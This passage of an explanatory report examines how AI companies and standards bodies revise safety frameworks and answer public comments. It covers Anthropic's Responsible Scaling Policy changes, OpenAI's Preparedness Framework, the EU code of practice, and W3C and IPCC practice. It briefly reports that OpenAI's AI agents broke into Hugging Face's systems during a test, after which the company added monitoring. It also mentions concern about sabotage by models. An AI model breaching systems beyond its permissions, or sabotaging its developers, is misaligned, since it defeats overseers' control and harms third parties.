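An update may not bind everyone who signed the original. In the third draft, the chairs noted that signatories would have to sign any update themselves. A company that disliked a stricter version could presumably decline, but it would have to show some other way that it complied with the AI Act.

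The chairs also saw a need for emergency updates to prevent imminent, large-scale, irreversible harm. The AI Office would review these only after they had taken effect. The chairs hadn't decided who would issue them or how, and asked for suggestions. The Commission's questions and answers, last updated in July 2026, describe regular reviews and formal updates but no emergency procedure. Such a procedure would leave little or no time for comments before an update, so publishing the reasons for it would be particularly important.

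Other documents may take over parts of the code. The AI Office suggested in a note in the second draft that the list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because the definition has to apply to every provider, not just signatories. The independent chairs would then no longer decide where discrimination belonged. A harmonised standard may also replace the code once it is ready. If CEN and CENELEC wrote that standard under their present rules, the public would no longer get explanatory notes, only the enquiry draft and the final text.

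A separate EU code covers the marking of AI-generated content, so that people can tell, for example, when a machine has produced or altered an image. It covers the output that people see, whereas the general-purpose code deals mainly with models and their documentation. The Commission's questions and answers explain how the two codes fit together, but they do not say how many people took part in drafting the second code or how its drafters handled comments, so they provide no evidence that the process was more open than it was for the general-purpose code.

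## How do AI companies revise their own safety frameworks?

Anthropic publishes more about changes to its safety framework than OpenAI or Google DeepMind do about theirs. Outsiders can read old versions of Anthropic's framework and the company's reasons for most changes. But none of the three companies has a regular procedure for publishing a draft, collecting comments and recording a decision on each comment.

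### Who approves changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how the company may change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable, but doesn't need its agreement.

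Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, and to record the differences in a changelog. It only commits to keeping the current version online, but it lists every version since 2023 on a web page, with redlines for some.

| Company | Who approves a change | What the company publishes with a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Trust | The full text, a changelog, a note on the website and sometimes a redline or a longer post |
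| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The full text and a post that explains the main changes |
| Google DeepMind | Its 2025 framework named councils that approve plans for dangerous models, but gave no similar procedure for changes to the framework | The full text and a post that explains the main changes |

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the second in February 2025 and the third in September 2025. In its posts, the company describes what it added, such as a threshold for models that could manipulate people, but readers have to compare the versions to find out what it removed.

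Comments sometimes influence these documents. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 after "readers noted two areas" where the wording was unclear, and it explained a July revision by citing issues raised in discussion. It didn't name the readers, publish their comments, or mention any suggestions it had rejected.

### Anthropic's policy and its first rewrite

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy used if-then commitments, so if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones.

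Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly. It also said on its website that it had recently completed a round of tests three days late.

In the same note, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin that the old policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal, and it deserves credit for reporting them. But readers of the changelog alone wouldn't have learned that the company had just missed two of the requirements it was relaxing.

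### The security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its most disputed small edit to its safety framework on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The previous version of the standard explicitly did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly work for a government and have unusual skill or access. Version 2.2 widened this exclusion to any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised.

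On its website, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It gave its reasons in the changelog:

- The danger from chemical and biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the model.
- Relatively few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.
- For models that could automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

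A redline shows which words in the footnote changed, but not how many people the change affected. Critics read the definition of a sophisticated insider as covering any employee with access to systems that process model weights, which could be a large share of an AI company's technical staff. Anthropic published no figure, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the exception covered ten people or several hundred.

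The critics also argued that the exception could weaken protection against outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. They doubted that theft mattered so little for models that speed up AI research, since a less careful developer could use a stolen copy to catch up. Anthropic's reasons address the danger from weapons better than the danger of such a developer catching up.

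The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case keeping the old text might have put the company in breach of its own policy. That is possible, but the dates don't prove it. The company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It may also have understood the risks better once it had a real model to protect, which would be a good reason to change a rule written in advance.

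Outsiders couldn't choose between these explanations because they had no access to the security assessments. Even a short comment period would have helped, because critics could have asked, before the change took effect, how many employees the exception covered. Anthropic would then have had to answer or visibly decline to.

### The promise to define ASL-4

A second dispute began on the day of the release. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online AI publication Obsolete, cited Anthropic's promise in its 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had now released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, but Obsolete found no definition of ASL-4 in the current policy.

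An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But according to the changelog, Anthropic didn't drop its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance until version 2.1, in March 2025. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment, which it thought added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

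The website's note on version 2.1 mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced, and the version page has no redline for 2.1. Obsolete later clarified that the company had discussed the change in a redline PDF linked from the page.

The word "quietly" is therefore only partly fair. Anthropic had disclosed and explained the decision, but in a place where few people would look. A journalist investigating the promise missed the disclosure, and the spokesperson directed him to a different revision.

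Anthropic and Obsolete also disagreed about what the company had dropped. Anthropic told Obsolete that its policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to those capabilities. The changelog supports Obsolete, since it refers specifically to evaluations.

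### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It omits the opening statement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers understood that statement as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

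The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. But strong protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

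- Tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that wasn't enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and politics had turned towards competition and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

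Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have defeated the purpose. In the policy itself, it also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

To make up for the change, Anthropic introduced two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the dangers of the company's models. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

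Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund examined the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have attracted attention and signalled that the danger was serious, but a report that finds the risk too high and then justifies releasing the model would not. They also fear that other companies will cite the change when they weaken their own promises, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

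Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. A footnote in the old commitment had always allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. The commitment also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep.

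This is a strong argument for changing the policy, but the company could have been more direct about what it was giving up. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the post. The post never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was much clearer in a separate blog post outside the official record, where he called the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change" in version 3.

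Anthropic made some smaller changes without explaining them. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. They guess that Anthropic considers these unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model can fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it didn't use the change to avoid that work. But the company no longer promises the full safety argument that the old threshold would have required.

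### Four more versions by July

Anthropic kept revising the policy after February.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
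| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions, and reduces the number of staff who must receive complete Risk Reports |

The changelog is sometimes too brief to show whether a change makes the policy stricter. For version 3.3, Anthropic explained only that the revised weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold in version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By version 3.4, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Outsiders can see both changes by comparing the texts, but they would need to know a lot about weapons to judge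 the combined effect.

Anthropic explained the July changes more fully. Earlier versions required it to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had normal clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else gets a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic acknowledged the change and attributed it to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

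Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much repeated rewording can matter. In February, it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different, and in April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two of these increases into one year, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

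Under the July version, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The company also made clear that steady progress would not count, even if AI was doing much of the work and progress would have slowed without it.

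Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

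Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it had based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the July wording covers expected progress. The company might have reached a different answer under the February wording, which concerned what a single model could do.

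Anthropic keeps a separate record for its Roadmap in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. Anthropic also promises to keep old Roadmaps online and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. One goal was to build an internal method that finds at least as many weaknesses in its safeguards as the outside researchers it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported that it had reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can check the original wording to see that the company didn't make the goal easier, but they have to trust its account of the result.

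### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. The new version reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main risks, saying it would handle persuasion through its other policies.

OpenAI's revision included a clause similar to Anthropic's escape clause. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

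OpenAI explained these changes in a post, but its list was incomplete. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, compared the list with the old and new frameworks and found that it left out a change. The new framework no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss.

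In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. The previous month, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to the break-in.

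OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its safety framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company isolated risky work from the internet and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power.

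In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under its existing framework. The company had not finished rewriting the framework in time for the decision that made the rewrite urgent. This at least meant that OpenAI judged the model by a standard it had already published. It is unclear whether the company has since finished the rewrite.

### Public input on the Model Spec

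OpenAI has come closest to publishing a record of accepted and rejected proposals, but for a different document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave towards users. In August 2025 it reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to the same question and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with the Model Spec and turned the main disagreements into proposed changes.

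The company published the changes it adopted and briefly explained why it did not adopt some of the others. For instance, it refused to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. It postponed a change on erotica for adults, saying it agreed in principle but needed to do more research and product work. It also released the participants' rankings and explanations as a dataset.

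These reasons are more useful than anything the three companies have published about rejected changes to their safety frameworks. A critic could reply that smaller amounts of tailored political content would be harmless, or ask what research was still missing. But the participants answered a survey rather than commenting on a draft. OpenAI chose the questions and wrote the proposals, so a concern outside those questions had little chance of becoming a proposal. The exercise also covered the models' behaviour, not the thresholds at which OpenAI would stop a release.

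In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and "faithfulness to human intent" (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). To check whether the changes from the survey have survived, readers now have to look for their substance under new headings.

### What the law requires

Companies published all this voluntarily until January 2026, when SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, took effect. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice.

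| Rule | When it applies | What the company must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | After a material change to the framework | Publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days | Whether a change is material, at least at first, and how much detail to give |
| RAISE Act (New York) | After a material change, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
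| EU code of practice | After any update | Write a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days | Whether the public needs to see a summary in order to assess or reduce the risks |

California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must review their safety frameworks every year and describe how they update them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

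SB 53 doesn't define a material change. Under the law, Anthropic could have argued that its May 2025 edit was immaterial because it affected only a footnote, while its critics would have said that it removed much of the standard. If the company was right, it would not have had to publish a justification. The attorney general could have disagreed, but only after noticing the edit.

SB 53 also does not require a company to publish a draft, invite comments, mark the changes or keep the old version online. A company can comply by publishing the new text and a paragraph of reasons four weeks after changing its framework. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the date they take effect is stricter.

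The EU code requires companies to give reasons for small changes as well as large ones. But companies send the changelog to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. European officials may therefore learn more about a revision than American readers do, while European readers may learn less.

A company can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. This lets it keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on catastrophic risks, but it may also mean that Anthropic can change the better-known policy without a legal duty to publish a justification. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. His criticism appears in a list that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic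 Versus Anthropic*.

### How outsiders track changes

Journalists and campaigners can find changes to a company's safety framework without relying on its changelog. The Internet Archive saves copies of web pages and lets anyone compare two of them. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, tracks changes to their policies. A comparison program can mark the differences between any two versions, which can reveal edits that a company didn't announce if someone saved the earlier copy.

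A program that compares versions of a policy doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. Between versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic changed "moved forward training" to "moved forward with training", and "high quality" to "high quality standards". The program marks these edits the same way it marks the new definition of a dangerous biological model. In PDF files, it can also wrongly mark invisible characters and shifted page breaks as changes to the text.

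Short edits can change more than long ones, so sorting edits by length doesn't identify the important ones. The May 2025 change to the security standard took up part of a footnote, yet it may have exempted much of the technical staff. By contrast, the renaming of a risk category from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" appears in several places, although the definition stayed almost the same.

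The method also fails on a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, because the program marks nearly every line as changed. Readers then have to search the new text for each old commitment and check whether it is still a promise. A requirement for strong security can move from a list of promises to a list of recommendations with almost the same wording, and a program may show only that a paragraph has moved.

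People who compare versions by hand make mistakes too, as Obsolete's clarification about the ASL-4 promise shows. It helps to read the changelog, the redline and any post together, and to ask the company about anything missing from them. The text may still lag behind what the company does. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training and rebuilt its monitoring in the summer of 2026, but it did not rewrite its framework between July and the start of September.

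## Which bodies answer every comment in public?

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come closest to answering every comment in public. Both expect a draft's writers to answer comments on it, and outsiders can read most of the answers.

Two other bodies do part of this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, discusses its drafts on public mailing lists. ISEAL publishes codes of practice for organisations that set sustainability standards, and its procedure has included a summary of how it dealt with comments.

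| Body | Who answers comments | When the answers appear |
|---|---|---|
| W3C | The working group that wrote the draft | While the draft can still change |
| IETF | Anyone in the discussion, including the draft's author | As soon as someone sends a reply to the mailing list |
| ISEAL | The steering group in charge of the revision, in a summary | Between two rounds of consultation |
| IPCC | The report's authors | After the report comes out |

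### Replies and reasons at W3C

A W3C group has "formally addressed" a comment only when it has sent the reviewer a substantive public response. Under the 2023 edition of these rules, in W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), the response should include reasons, such as a technical explanation, so a bare "not accepted" would not be enough.

However, most of these duties are worded with "should", which allows exceptions. Groups "should" answer every substantive comment on a technical report, keep a summary of the issues and answers, and record interesting proposals that they didn't adopt.

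The rules are stricter about Formal Objections. Anyone, including people outside W3C, can file one against a decision, and W3C must publish a record of any objection that concerns a public document. Staff first look for a compromise. If they can't find one, they have 90 days from the objection to start forming a council from two elected boards.

The council must publish its decision, its reasons, any minority opinion and the names of those who took part. Its discussions are confidential, and its report must not attribute a position to any individual. Members can therefore speak frankly, as in JTC 21, but outsiders know who made the decision.

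W3C is less open when it asks its member organisations to approve a standard. Their comments go to an archive open only to staff or to members, though each organisation can publish its own comments.

W3C also keeps a public list of comments when it revises its own rules. The list for the March 2019 edition has 67 entries. Most include the commenter's name, and all include an outcome and links to the discussion.

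| Outcome | Number of comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 |
| Deferred | 19 |
| Retracted | 4 |
| Rejected | 2 |
| Duplicate | 1 |
| Out of scope | 1 |

In entry 50, Larry Masinter asked W3C to mention OpenStand, a set of shared principles for open standards. The entry lists the outcome as "Rejected" and links to a reply, but the entry itself doesn't include a reason or the name of whoever made the decision.

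The 19 deferred comments deserve more attention than the two rejections. Deferring an idea can be sensible if it needs more work, but the commenter still doesn't get the change. One deferred comment asked W3C to require answers to comments on charters, the documents that set up working groups. Six years later, W3C (2025) announced a new phase for drafting charters, with formal tracking of issues and decisions. This doesn't prove the comment led to the change, but anyone interested could follow the idea from one edition to the next.

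W3C has applied similar methods to AI. In March 2023 a group asked to advance its draft of the Web Neural Network API, which lets web pages run AI models on a user's device. According to the request, the group had addressed 95 issues and 68 remained open. Some open issues may be editorial or concern later versions, so a large number isn't necessarily a bad sign. Readers can check each one in the group's public tracker.

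### An objection about a paywalled ISO standard

In 2026 a W3C council ruled on whether a web standard, Digital Credentials, could depend on an ISO/IEC standard that people have to buy. Digital Credentials covers how browsers present documents such as digital driving licences, and developers need the ISO/IEC text to implement one part of it.

Someone filed a Formal Objection in February, and staff reported on it in April. W3C's report (2026) sets out the objector's arguments and explains why the council overruled them.

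| Objector's argument | Council's answer |
|---|---|
| The charge makes the web standard harder to review and implement. | The council agreed. But without the reference, the standard would exclude many government-issued credentials, and developers might use methods outside the browser's secure system. |
| The reference conflicts with W3C's preference for free standards. | The council allowed it as a narrow exception. |
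| W3C has few other opportunities to press for free access to the ISO/IEC standard. | It gave no direct answer, but recommended that staff keep working with ISO and IEC on free access. |
| W3C shouldn't rely on the standard becoming free later. | It gave no direct answer, though its reasons don't depend on this happening. |

W3C's 2023 rules say a council should address each argument in an objection. The third argument most needed a fuller answer. If W3C accepts the reference anyway, ISO and IEC have less reason to make the standard free, and the council didn't explain what other pressure W3C could apply.

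An outsider can make this criticism because both the argument and the answer are on record. The report also says that the decision was unanimous, although some members, whom it doesn't name, would have preferred simply to endorse the staff's report. Marcos Cáceres, one of the editors of Digital Credentials, gave up his seat on the council, and the report doesn't say why.

The council also recommended that groups wanting similar exceptions document why they need the paywalled standard, whether a free alternative exists and who would be unable to review the result. Groups would then have to justify an exception before anyone objected to it.

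### Public arguments at the IETF

The IETF tries to settle technical questions without counting votes. At meetings, participants may hum for the option they prefer, which gives the chair a rough idea of opinion (Resnick, 2014, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*).

Under Resnick's definition of rough consensus, a group must address every issue but need not accommodate every objector. He argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, for example if the hundred repeat an objection the group has already answered. Under ISO's rules, a draft with that vote would fail. The IETF's approach gives a good argument more weight than a large delegation, but it relies heavily on the chair to judge whether an answer was adequate.

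The IETF handled Resnick's own document through its usual public process. IETF's *Last Call* (2013) asked for comments on version 05 of the draft by 4 November 2013, to be sent to a public mailing list or, exceptionally, to the steering group that approves documents. IETF's *Document Action* (2014) announced in April that the steering group had approved version 07, and named Jari Arkko as the contact.

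Readers can compare the two versions, search the mailing list for the objections and see whom to ask about the decision, but no table links each objection to a change. For a contested draft, they may have to read hundreds of messages to find out what happened to one comment, and some messages may have received no reply.

Outsiders can trace a steering group member's objection more easily than an ordinary participant's, because each member enters a position on a public ballot page. A member who chooses "Discuss" holds up the document and has to describe the problem.

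### ISEAL's summaries

ISEAL's method was to summarise its answers while people could still respond to them. ISEAL (2010) set out these steps for the next review of its code:

1. A steering group takes charge of the revision.
2. The public has 60 days to comment.
3. The steering group writes a "synopsis of how comments were addressed", along with a proposal for the revision.
4. If issues remain, a second consultation lasts 30 or 60 days.

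A synopsis can explain the main decisions in a few pages, but readers have to trust that it is accurate, as with California's summary of feedback on its AI report. Publishing it between comment rounds lets people respond before the revision is finished. If the synopsis reported that nobody could verify a tester's independence, a hospital could propose a clearer definition in the second round instead of waiting years for the next revision.

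ISEAL's *Standard-Setting Code* (2014) also invited comments at any time, for use in the next review. ISEAL has since merged its codes, and says the combined version went through two rounds of consultation, in 2022 and 2023, and took effect in March 2024.

### The IPCC's answers

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. The book chapter *Peer Review* explains that the IPCC's lead authors review a draft first, then outside experts and organisations do, and finally governments. Anyone who claims expertise can comment. The authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes all the comments and responses after the assessment ends.

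This goes further than W3C's rule, which says only "should". It also publishes government comments, which NIST and the EU's code of practice have done only in part or not at all. But a reviewer who finds a response unconvincing can't use the published record to challenge it until the next assessment, several years later. The delay lets authors finish their work before the public disputes each response.

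IPCC (2013) lists seven sets of amendments to the procedures between 1999 and 2013. *Peer Review* describes the process as increasingly inclusive and transparent.

Even a rule that covers every comment doesn't guarantee a complete record. Robertson (2025), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, claims that one reviewer's comments on a draft chapter are missing from the files the IPCC published. He was a lead author of that chapter and posted a spreadsheet that he said came from the IPCC's internal system. This is one former author's account, and any omission could be a clerical error. But an outsider without the spreadsheet would have had little chance of noticing it.

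Numbering every comment as it arrives would help readers notice when one may be missing. W3C's comment list for the 2019 rules, for example, runs from 1 to 68 but has no number 27, so a reader can ask about the gap.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has a role in general-purpose AI similar to the IPCC's in climate research. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. A panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advises him on developing the report.

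Twenty-nine countries each nominated a panel member for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The more than 100 experts who contributed had "full discretion" over the content, so a government's nominee could ask for a change but couldn't insist on one.

The report's principles and procedures include a promise of an open process, but it is unclear whether this covers releasing the panel's comments and the writers' responses. Releasing them would let readers check whether the experts resisted any government request to play down a risk, instead of having to take their independence on trust. Doing so after publication, as the IPCC does, wouldn't give governments any more power over the text.

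### China's TC260

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, asks the public to comment on its AI drafts. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that TC260 took comments on its draft AI Security Standards System from 26 January to 21 February 2025. The period included the Lunar New Year holiday. The draft identifies the standards China needs to deal with risks in AI models, data, systems and uses.

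Outsiders can learn about some comments from the people who sent them. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024) announced that its members had commented on a TC260 draft about labelling data for generative AI, pointing out inconsistencies and unclear guidelines. The notice doesn't quote the changes they wanted or give TC260's response.

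It is unclear whether TC260 publishes a table of comments and decisions with its AI standards. Some other Chinese drafts come with a note that has a place for part of this information. One such note, *《智能网联汽车时空数据安全处理基本要求》编制说明* (2024), accompanies a proposed compulsory standard on location data from connected cars. It comes from 自然资源部地图技术审查中心, a centre that reviews maps for the Ministry of Natural Resources.

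The contents page lists a section, about a page long at most, on how the drafters handled major disagreements, what they decided and why. This could give outsiders the reasons for the most serious decisions, but a request to replace one "should" with "shall" might not count as major.

### How much work is a public table?

Answering every comment probably takes less time than it first appears. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI received roughly 1,600 responses. If each raised five points, there would be 8,000 points to answer. If someone needed ten minutes to record a decision on each point and write a short reason, the work would take about 1,330 hours, or just over 100 hours for each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs.

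Many responses would make the same points. If staff could group these into 2,000 distinct points, writing the answers would take only about 330 hours. Sorting the original 8,000 points at two minutes each would add about 270 hours, for a total of about 600.

The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes:

| Minutes per answer | 8,000 separate answers | 2,000 grouped answers, including sorting |
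|---|---|---|
| 5 | 670 hours | 430 hours |
| 10 | 1,330 hours | 600 hours |
| 20 | 2,670 hours | 930 hours |

None of these figures includes reading the comments and deciding what to do about them, which the drafters have to do anyway.

Deadlines may be a bigger problem than the total. On the same assumptions, separate answers to the 354 submissions on the code's first draft would have taken 295 hours. Each chair and vice-chair would have spent about 23 hours on them during the three weeks they had to rewrite the text. They could have published the answers after the code was finished, but commenters would then have lost the chance to respond.

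For standards committees, the extra work would be much smaller because they already record comments and answers in a table. At one minute per comment, checking the 1,288 enquiry comments on EN 18286 and their answers for personal or confidential information would take about 21 hours, and the table would then be ready to publish. The workload is a weak reason for CEN and CENELEC to keep the table private, though they may have other reasons.

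Better tools would also save time. IPCC (2023) surveyed its authors and found that outdated tools for handling review comments added to their burden. Many suggested an online system, which would spare them from merging spreadsheets. W3C groups can build the record as they work. W3C's *[MINUTES] VCWG VCALM 2026-04-07* (2026) records a request for the people running one group to document its decisions in the issue tracker and link them to the changes in the text, to meet W3C's requirements for a disposition of comments.

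### What grouping loses

Grouping comments saves time, but it can hide the differences between them. Suppose three people comment on the hospital's clause about independent testing:

- The hospital wants "shall" instead of "should".
- A university wants the committee to define an independent tester as someone who wrote none of the system's code.
- A small company wants permission to use its own staff.

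An editor might group these comments under "independent testing" and reply that nobody can verify a tester's independence. That reply addresses the hospital's comment but not the university's definition, which might solve the problem, and it is unrelated to the small company's request.

A grouped answer may also hide how many people raised a point and who they were. The number would help readers judge how widespread a concern was, though it wouldn't settle what to do. Who commented also matters, because ten hospitals with the same complaint may have found a common problem, while ten branches of one company may have copied each other's text.

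The body could reduce these losses by publishing the original comments and listing each comment's number beside the grouped answer that covers it. Commenters could then check that the editor had put their comments in the right group. If the comments are confidential, as they were for the EU's code, the body could send each commenter the relevant numbers privately.

### Testing a process by sampling rejected comments

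An outsider can test any of these processes by randomly sampling the comments that didn't change the text, including those marked "deferred" or "noted". Searching only for "rejected" would have found just two comments in W3C's 2019 list.

Thirty comments are enough to reveal a common fault. If one in ten rejections lacked a reason, a random sample of 30 would miss the problem only about 4% of the time. For each comment, the outsider would ask three questions:

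1. **Is there a reason?** Bjoern Hoehrmann complained to W3C in 2005 about a working group that had taken about 21 months to reject one of his requests. Its reply included some personal remarks but no explanation beyond "at this time we are not able to agree with your request".
2. **Does the reason meet the objection?** This takes some knowledge of the subject, so two people should judge each answer separately and compare their results. The committee's answer to the hospital would pass, even though the hospital has a good reply to it.
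3. **Did someone answerable give it?** The answer should come from a named person or body that commenters can challenge. At W3C, member organisations can appeal against a council's decision. If at least 5% of them support the appeal, all of them vote on it.

The results can help commenters as well as researchers. Florian Rivoal, an editor of W3C's process rules, has pointed out that if a table shows a group dismissed feedback without seriously considering it, people have grounds for a formal objection to how the group handled it.

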